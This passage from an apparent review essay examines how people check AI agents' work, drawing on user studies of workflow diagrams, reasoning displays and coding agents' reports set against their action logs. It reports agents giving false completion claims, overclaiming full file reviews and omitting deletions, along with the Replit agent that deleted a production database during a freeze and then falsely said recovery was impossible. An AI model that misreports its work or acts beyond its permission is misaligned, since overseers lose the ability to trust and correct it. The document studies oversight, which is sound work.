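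A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Workflow diagrams and chat records

Although the flowchart had a weak result, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from a different kind of diagram. The paper's system, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. A reviewer can open each step to see its input and output data, and can rerun it.

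Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed two or three office tasks each. In the chat condition, they saw the original prompt, a list of completed steps and the output. In the diagram condition, they could also open the workflow. Every run contained an error, either in the prompt or in what the agent did with it. Participants judged that the task had gone wrong in 7 of 23 chat sessions and 15 of 23 diagram sessions.

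| Task | Error | Chat | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | The agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organise a list of books | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

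The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the diagram's shape. In the news task, a reviewer could follow the arrow from the relevant articles and see that it led to the wrong place. In the book task, one participant pointed out that a third branch was missing. The error with the customer reviews was also visible, because nothing connected the old reviews to the step that should have filtered the new ones. Most people still missed it, since a missing connection is hard to notice unless you already expect one.

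The diagram gave reviewers little help with the job-applicant task, where the error lay in the content of a CV. The step that checked each applicant's location was present and in the right order but gave the wrong result. A reasonable process was misleading in the web studies for the same reason. A diagram can show that a step is missing or out of order, but a reviewer has to open the step to find out whether the agent did it properly.

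Half of the eight additional catches came from the news task, but Wu and colleagues still found a significant benefit using a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that the diagram multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 14. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 100, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Every run was faulty, so this study, like the one with Operator, can't measure false alarms. The diagram may simply have made people more suspicious. Specific remarks, such as the one about the third branch, are evidence against that explanation for some of the faults people caught. Including a few sound runs would have shown whether it explains the rest.

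How participants checked the run also mattered. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them accepted the applicant screening because three CVs had gone in and three rows had come out. Both people who looked only at the diagram were wrong. Participants who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 6 of 10 chat sessions and 11 of 13 diagram sessions. They chose their own methods, so more careful people may have compared sources more often. Still, participants checked only the output or did no visible checking in 13 of the 23 chat sessions and in none of the diagram sessions.

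This diagram may have done better than the earlier flowchart for two further reasons. Trace2Flow built it from the agent's recorded tool calls, with the real inputs and outputs attached, whereas the flowchart followed the agent's account of its work. The diagram also gave people information that the chat record lacked, so the benefit may come from access to the evidence as much as from the visual format, and the study can't separate the two.

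An experiment on arithmetic problems comes closer to isolating the effect of layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people step-by-step solutions from a language model, most of which contained a planted error. Each person saw one of four formats, all made from the same underlying solutions. Participants verified 85.6% of the solutions correctly with an interactive graph and 73.5% with ordinary text, and they were slightly faster with the graph.

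That graph showed every number and calculation beside the original problem, so reviewers had all they needed to find the mistake. Interactive versions of the text and of a program-like format scored 80.6% and 82.5%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the highlighting, summaries and step-by-step controls that the new formats shared. A school arithmetic problem with four to seven steps is also far shorter than most agent runs, and all of its steps are visible on screen.

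### Finding facts and stopping bad actions

A clearer display can save time when people know what they are looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their own interface for long agent runs with an existing dashboard. Eight people answered questions about two machine-learning runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard.

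Each of the eight people used both interfaces, and the team's statistical test calculates how often chance alone would produce such consistent differences. For eight people, the smallest p-value it can give is 2 in 256, or 0.008. The questions about how the agent spent its time reached that value, which means that all eight people answered them faster with AgentGUI. Eight people are therefore enough to establish this part of the result, at least for people and runs like these.

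But the participants were looking up facts, and they knew from the quiz where to find them. A reviewer of the museum run has no quiz to guide her, so she has to think of checking whether the date changed. AgentGUI would probably help her find the answer once she thought to check, but the experiment didn't test whether it would lead her to do so.

Reviewers can also step in before a run is over. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The arrangement more reliably affected how often people met a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based arrangements, but people's success at intervening did not improve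 to the same extent. Interviews suggested that intervention depended partly on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

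## Coding agents' own reports set against their action logs

When a coding agent finishes, the developer usually gets only a closing message written by the agent, not a flowchart or checklist. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the work these messages cover, using SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions come from Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

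A session can leave three records: the plan the agent states in advance, the action log, and the agent's final report on what it did. The researchers used a language model to extract the planned steps and reported claims from the agent's prose. Software then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into six types, such as read, write and execute, so that the researchers could compare the prose with the tool calls.

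### Omission, recoverability and repair in a short session

Suppose a museum asks a coding agent to fix a website that prints the wrong date on tickets. The agent states a plan: "I'll read the date code, correct it and run the tests." The log of the run looks like this:

```
1  read     dates.py
2  read     test_dates.py
3  read     settings.py
4  execute  run the tests               -> 1 failed
5  read     tickets.py
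6  execute  delete folder old_bookings  -> deleted
7  read     dates.py
8  write    dates.py                    -> saved
```

The agent then reports, "I read the date code, corrected it and ran the tests." It did all three things, but it ran the tests only before the correction, and it doesn't mention deleting the old bookings.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

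omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

The three claims match actions 1, 8 and 4, so omission is 1 − 3/8, or 0.63.

Recoverability measures how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. A model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies. The researchers compare that list with the log using an F1 score, which penalises both wrong entries and missing ones:

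F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions listed + actions logged)

Here the model would list one read, one write and one execute. All three match, so the score is 6/11, or 0.55.

The repair index shows whether the report follows the plan more closely than it follows the log. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of action types that appears in the same order in two records, even if other actions come in between:

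repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

The report and the plan both list read, write, execute, so their longest common subsequence (LCS) is three actions long. The log has no execute after the write, so its LCS with the report is only two. Repair is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33, which is positive because the report is closer to the plan than to the log. A related measure, divergence, shows how far the work departed from the plan. It equals 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan, which is also 0.33 here.

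### How much a short report can cover

Across the real sessions, reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the logged actions. Recoverability averaged 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. That description may overstate how much was recovered, because if every action the model listed were correct, a score of 0.20 would mean it had listed only 11% of the log. The model also had to name only the type of each action, not which file the agent read or which command it ran.

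The omission figure reflects how short the reports are more than how much readers learn from them. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of the actions. If an agent wrote "I updated all twelve date files", the reader would learn about twelve actions, but the method would count only one.

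Omitting actions from a report is not a form of deception. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and useless as a summary. Hicks's one-page summary of the robbery testimony worked fairly well because it kept the facts that mattered. In the coding sessions, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is a weak indicator of bad work.

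Relying on an agent's report is harder when a reviewer is looking for one unusual action, such as the deleted bookings. In SWE-chat, 1,148 tool calls, or 0.3%, were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not measure how often reports mentioned these commands. Suppose 5% of runs include an unauthorized deletion, and agents report deletions no more often than other actions. A report that mentions no deletion should lower the reviewer's estimate from 5% to only 4.6%. If agents report half of all deletions, the estimate should fall to 2.6%. In either case, she would learn far more by searching the log for delete commands.

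Even an action log may not show everything an agent did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs a script, the log records one command but not the files the script opens or the websites it contacts.

### When leaving something out misleads

An omission is more serious when the user has asked for the missing information. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files containing planted defects and explain what they had covered. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

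| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In four out of five of those runs, the agent either falsely claimed a full review in its report or did not disclose that it had left files unopened. At most 47% of the claims of full review were true, and that assumes every agent that opened all the files said so.

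The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, but they had warned their users. A reviewer who ranked agents only by defects found would put these honest agents last. The high rates of false claims partly reflect the study's design. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims, so agents may overclaim less in ordinary work.

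### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents in the SWE-chat study abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The study's repair index measures how much more an agent's report resembles its plan than its action log. The median index was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the index tended to be higher when the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when agents abandon it, though they don't infer any intent to mislead.

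Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log. Repair can therefore be above zero only when the work diverges from the plan, whatever the agent writes.

The way the software sorted actions may also contribute. It classified plans and reports by their wording, but classified the actions in the log by tool and command. If an agent plans to "fix" a file, does it with a shell command and reports that it "fixed" the file, the plan and the report might both count as "write" and the log as "execute". An accurate report would then look like drift. The researchers could test for both problems by swapping reports between sessions and seeing how much of the correlation remained.

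The evidence for the drift is therefore weaker than the evidence that the reports are brief. If the drift is real, it would matter most to a reviewer who had approved the plan. The museum's agent reported exactly the steps it had proposed, in the same order, so such a reviewer would have no reason to ask whether it had rerun the tests after the correction.

### Claims that the log does not support

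Some reports are false as well as short. One agent in SWE-chat reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes into a project, but its log contained no command to create one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to count false claims by having a language model check claims against the log. To validate the model's checks, a human coder assessed 99 claims without seeing the model's judgments.

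| | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human found support in the log | 29 | 7 |
| Human found no support | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported. If rejecting an unsupported claim counts as a hit, the model's d′ (sensitivity) was about 0.6 and its c (criterion) about 0.5, so it was poor at telling supported claims from unsupported ones and biased towards accepting the agent's claims. These rates apply only to the sample, which the researchers had balanced across the model's verdicts. They reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's overall count of unsupported claims. A company that relied on a similar check could give reviewers false reassurance, much as the green ticks did by repeating an agent's own claims.

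Two months later, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a team that included Microsoft researchers, published *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They manually compared 435 reports from the same collection with the earlier conversation and tool records. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The published results imply that roughly one in five individual claims was false or unsupported. One researcher made the judgments and another verified them, so the two did not judge independently.

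Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claims agents make, using a separate set of 339 that agents admitted after users challenged them. Most (69%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, the agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check it had run tested the previous version.

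A reviewer who looked only for evidence of testing would have found it in both cases. She would also have needed to check whether the test covered the work the agent claimed to have finished. Because the collection includes only claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted, subtler errors may be more common than these figures suggest.

Correcting the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though half the cases took less than six minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions.

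Admissions of failure appear more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and improving other agents. Its records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, up to about 13% of such admissions could still be false.

Software can also do better at checking claims than the failed SWE-chat test suggests. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and the earlier records. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the faithful ones (d′ of about 2.0). Their specialised detector, which used the same model to look for the known kinds of error, found 87% and wrongly flagged 2% (d′ of about 3.1).

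The failed check had used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the better model from that of the easier claims. Yang and colleagues also warn that their own judgments may share some of the detector's errors.

### Pull requests that describe missing changes

An agent that opens a pull request writes a description for the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept the change. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the agent had changed the kinds of files it mentioned, and whether the wording matched the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly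 inconsistent with the code.

That is far below the 37% in the manual study, but the two figures measure different things. The score would not flag a false "all tests pass" claim if the description was the right length and mentioned the right files. Even among the mismatches it was meant to detect, it flagged only 55% of the clear cases in a human-labelled sample.

The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, in 45% of them, was describing changes that the code did not contain. Another 22% left out significant changes.

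Maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests whose descriptions were highly inconsistent with their changes, compared with 80% of the rest. This doesn't mean that maintainers usually spotted the mismatch. More than half of the inconsistent pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates were about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all, and a maintainer would reject an empty one whether or not she had read the description.

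Human developers write imperfect descriptions too. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, measuring how closely each description matched the pull request's commit messages. People scored 0.88 and agents 0.86. The gap is small, but similar wording is a weak test of truth because a description can repeat a false claim from a commit message.

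### How developers review finished work

In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards and relied on shortcuts to make it manageable.

Several reviewers treated the agent's plan as a good guide to what it had done. One looked at the plan and the final result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan seems risky, since agents in the SWE-chat sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps.

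Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said test results were easier to review than the code, although several noted that relying on them works only if the tests are good. Others skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its closing summary for anything odd. Skimming may catch a strange function name, but it is unlikely to reveal that the agent ran a test on the wrong version.

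Some developers trusted agents most when they knew least about the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake. A more careful developer approved each line individually because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

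The 17 people interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but don't measure how many errors they miss as a result.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues tests reliance on passing checks more directly. Each participant did six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong but passed the checks (a silent defect), and in two it visibly failed them. People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The researchers used smart glasses and a watch to record what people did, where they looked and how their bodies responded, and also asked them how thoroughly they had checked.

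Participants easily found the visible failures, which came with a comment explaining the fault. To find the silent defects, they had to think of a suitable test. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a gym member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

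The 43 defects that people failed to fix show where their checking broke down:

| Where checking stopped | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced evidence that could expose the defect. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, video viewers knew that the witness had seen little but made less use of that fact. A clearer display of test results would not have helped most of these programmers, because the results they needed did not exist. A list of untested requirements might have helped more.

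Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only 1 of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes. Average confidence was similar on the two tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1 out of 5. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. They also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

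Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to add checks of their own, but the checks they added were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants may also have become more suspicious of correct programs, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for these.

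### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

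The agent admitted what it had done but gave a false account of the consequences. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the project back to an earlier version. According to his posts from the time, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent said that recovery was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin at first relied on this statement, then found that the rollback worked. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged it.

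He already had reason to doubt the agent, because the day before he reported the successful rollback, he had complained that it was inventing data and lying about a test. Perhaps the agent's statement about recovery seemed more believable because it came with a confession and made the agent look worse. The statement is also an exception to the pattern in *AgentSWE*, where no admission of failure proved false.

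An action log could have confirmed that the agent deleted the database, but not whether the loss was permanent. Lemkin needed evidence from outside the run to check that. Such evidence was available in Replit's documentation, which described a rollback as reversing database changes too, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out.

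## Raw reasoning, summaries and arguments shown with the same answers

Jason Lemkin could test his agent's claim about the lost database by trying the rollback. Reviewers often can't run such a test and must decide using only the answer and any text the model supplies with it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five versions of that situation, using answers from one model and varying the accompanying text between groups.

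### Problems that people could follow but not solve

The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who had studied these subjects but not to the level of the exam. The format of an explanation would make little difference to someone who could solve the problem and check the answer directly, or to someone who knew too little mathematics to follow any explanation. A reviewer is in a similar position to these graduates when an agent works in a field she only partly understands, like the developer who released a feature in an unfamiliar programming language.

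Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, so accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were selected at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

One problem asked for the value of an integral. All five groups saw the answer from DeepSeek R1, a model whose raw reasoning text is available to users. This is what each group saw with it:

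- **Answer only:** nothing else.
- **Raw reasoning:** R1's full text, which tries a symmetry trick, breaks off with "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then checks the trick.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of that text, written by another model in under 250 words.
- **Argument for the answer:** a case for R1's answer by a third model, DeepSeek V3, which received only the problem and the answer.
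- **Arguments for and against:** V3's case for the answer, followed by reasons it might be wrong.

R1's answer to the integral was correct. The case against it was a list of mistakes somebody might make, such as misapplying the symmetry trick, with no claim that R1 had made any of them.

### How informative the reasoning was

The plan was for 25 people per group, but the published percentages imply that two groups had 24. Each acceptance figure is therefore based on about 100 judgments.

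| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

As before, d′ measures sensitivity, and a higher c means more reluctance to object.

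Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, correct or not. Their figures for raw reasoning don't fit this description well, since people who read it accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than the answer-only group did, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones.

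People shown the raw reasoning accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If the reasoning had only made them readier to accept answers, leaving d′ at 0.16, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. For the one-sided argument, the same calculation gives 69% of wrong answers accepted, compared with an actual 58%.

The sample is too small to rank the formats. If the judgments are independent, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two has a standard error of about 0.26. The gap between raw reasoning and the bare answer (0.42) could be due to chance, and the gap between raw reasoning and two-sided arguments (0.04) is negligible. An experiment would need about 75 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.42. But the d′ for raw reasoning is three standard errors above zero, so people who read the reasoning could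 probably tell correct answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance.

Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with raw reasoning, 43.6% with the summary, 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. Yet they write that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased false trust significantly. In a footnote, they attribute the answer-only group's high figure to its members' limited knowledge. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the other groups got something useful from the text.

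The paper's conclusion is easier to defend if it is narrowed to say that there is no sign raw reasoning helped people catch errors, which is a reviewer's main job. The true effect on acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14 points.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read two-sided arguments, and Palod and colleagues recommend the format for this reason. Much of the benefit may have come from caution, because these readers also accepted fewer correct answers (67.7%) than readers of the one-sided argument. If readers of the one-sided argument had simply become cautious enough to match that rate, they would have accepted about 51% of the wrong answers. Readers of the two-sided arguments accepted 46.9%, which is too close to 51% to show that the objections also improved their judgment. A list of possible mistakes that would fit almost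 any solution is more likely to create general doubt than to expose a particular error.

Making people more doubtful in general can still be useful when they trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a more selective approach, in which the AI gives reasons against its own answer only when the user's trust is high.

### Problems people said they knew

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often their later verdicts were correct. The numbers of judgments, in brackets, are inferred from the published percentages.

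| | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% (35) | 47% (97) | 47% (60) |
| Raw reasoning | 64% (11) | 62% (94) | 59% (95) |
| Summary | 79% (24) | 52% (83) | 57% (93) |
| Argument for the answer | 77% (13) | 61% (105) | 51% (82) |
| Arguments for and against | 62% (13) | 64% (89) | 57% (90) |

Palod and colleagues suggest that two-sided arguments help most when people are unsure they could solve the problem. The middle column fits this, although the lead over raw reasoning is only two points. Among people who could not solve the problem, raw reasoning led to the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9% for two-sided arguments). These differences are also too small to mean much.

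The numbers in brackets show that the answer-only group happened to start with more knowledge, which made the bare answer look like a better format in the main comparison than it was. People in that group said they knew the solution to 35 of 192 problems, compared with 11 of 200 in the raw-reasoning group. They said so before the AI's answer appeared, so the format cannot have caused the difference.

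After excluding problems that people said they knew, the answer-only group accepted 52% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of −0.15. The raw-reasoning group accepted 74% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.57. The gap is now about two and a half standard errors. It probably overstates the benefit of raw reasoning, because the answer-only group's negative d′ is more likely to reflect a run of bad guesses than people being systematically fooled by bare answers. Still, the exclusion strengthens the case that raw reasoning was informative to people who could not check the answer themselves.

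Raw reasoning might help because it contains hesitations, repeated checks and abandoned attempts. If R1's text tends to be messier when the answer is wrong, a reader could notice this without following the mathematics. A tidy summary would remove that clue. The results are compatible with this idea, but the experiment didn't test it.

### The explanation that people found most helpful

After each verdict, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the raw reasoning texts.

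V3 wrote the one-sided argument without seeing any of R1's work, so the argument couldn't show how R1 had reached its answer. The raw reasoning came before the answer, though it may not reflect what caused the answer. The gap in ratings between the one-sided argument and the raw reasoning is better supported than the differences in accuracy. Even if each person had given the same rating all eight times, so that each group supplied only 25 independent ratings, the gap would be about twice its standard error.

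Readers can also calculate from the published percentages how many answers people accepted when they found the text helpful and when they did not.

| | Helpful: correct accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Unhelpful: correct accepted | Unhelpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| Summary | 55 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 11 of 34 | 7 of 38 |
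| Argument for the answer | 66 of 84 | 49 of 82 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 18 |
| Arguments for and against | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |

People found the raw reasoning helpful for 62 of the 100 correct answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so finding it helpful was a weak sign that the answer was correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 43 of the 51 wrong ones. When they didn't, they rejected most of the wrong answers and about half of the correct ones. "Persuasive but not informative" is a fair description only of the reasoning that people found helpful.

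The ratings came after the verdicts, so the verdicts may have influenced the ratings rather than the other way around. Someone who had just rejected an answer might be reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats of reasoning on 50 people, with the same correct answers in every format. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts. However, plain step-by-step reasoning was better for finding errors that the researchers had added to some copies, and the preferred formats caused more false alarms about sound reasoning. The web-agent studies found a similar gap between what people like and what they can use.

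### An explanation in place of the evidence

A one-sided explanation did much more harm in an experiment where the other groups could consult evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details, such as a study's location and findings, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an AI's explanation without the article.

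The first two rows of this table follow from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the details were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct details accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong details accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct verdict | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
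| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

People who read the explanation accepted more than twice as many errors as those who had the article. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because most of the details were correct and they accepted nearly all of those. The estimates of d′ are also close, though the one for the explanation is rough because acceptance of correct details was so near 100%. The explanation seems mainly to have made people need more evidence before objecting, as Palod and colleagues claimed their own one-sided argument did.

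The instructions may have contributed to the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each detail and explain whether it thought the detail was correct. They had actually prompted that AI to justify the detail, although it sometimes explained why a wrong detail was wrong. Participants therefore had reason to treat its justifications as independent checks.

The three groups said they trusted their supporting material about equally. But people who read explanations rated the AI that had extracted the details higher (5.4 out of 7) than those who had the article (4.1) or the passages (4.3), even though all three groups checked the same AI's work. The explanations raised acceptance most for lists and summaries, which take more effort to verify than a single place name.

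The two experiments gave their comparison groups different evidence. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the other groups had the source news article, which could settle the question. In the exam experiment, the comparison group had only the answer, so even a biased argument might help. An agent's action log is more like the news article, so a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation instead of the log risks losing more than one who would otherwise have only the answer.

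### What people knew and the AI didn't

Reviewers sometimes know things that the agent doesn't. The person who wanted museum tickets for Saturday might know that her guests leave on Sunday morning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people less likely to use such knowledge.

In one experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and each judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI both had the candidates' scores for education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also had a personality score, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw no reasoning with the recommendation, one saw a single paragraph of reasoning and one saw three lines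 of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People with extra knowledge agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often when they saw its reasoning, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also gained less accuracy from that knowledge. The loss was modest, since even the group shown extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the accuracy gain.

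Part of the loss may be an artefact of how Chen and colleagues measured it. They calculated the gain by comparing the second set of candidates with the first, and they report that visible reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first set. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that people used their knowledge less. The higher rate of agreement with the AI is better evidence that they did, although it combines agreement with good and bad recommendations.

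Chen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the original reasoning, which they considered too long, before participants saw it. For the extensive version, they prompted the model to give three reasons supporting the final decision, as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they told it not to give any conclusion such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read one-sided arguments written like spontaneous thought, without the doubts that real reasoning text often contains. The results apply more to the polished accounts that many products display than to the raw text in the exam experiment.

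Although people made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, this did not fully protect them. The length of the reasoning did not measurably affect agreement, which suggests that shortening an explanation would not solve the problem either.

### Objections from a second model

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) had earlier proposed something similar to two-sided arguments, with the objection coming from a different model that had reached the opposite conclusion. In the experiment, 178 people decided whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. The explanations were highlighted words instead of prose.

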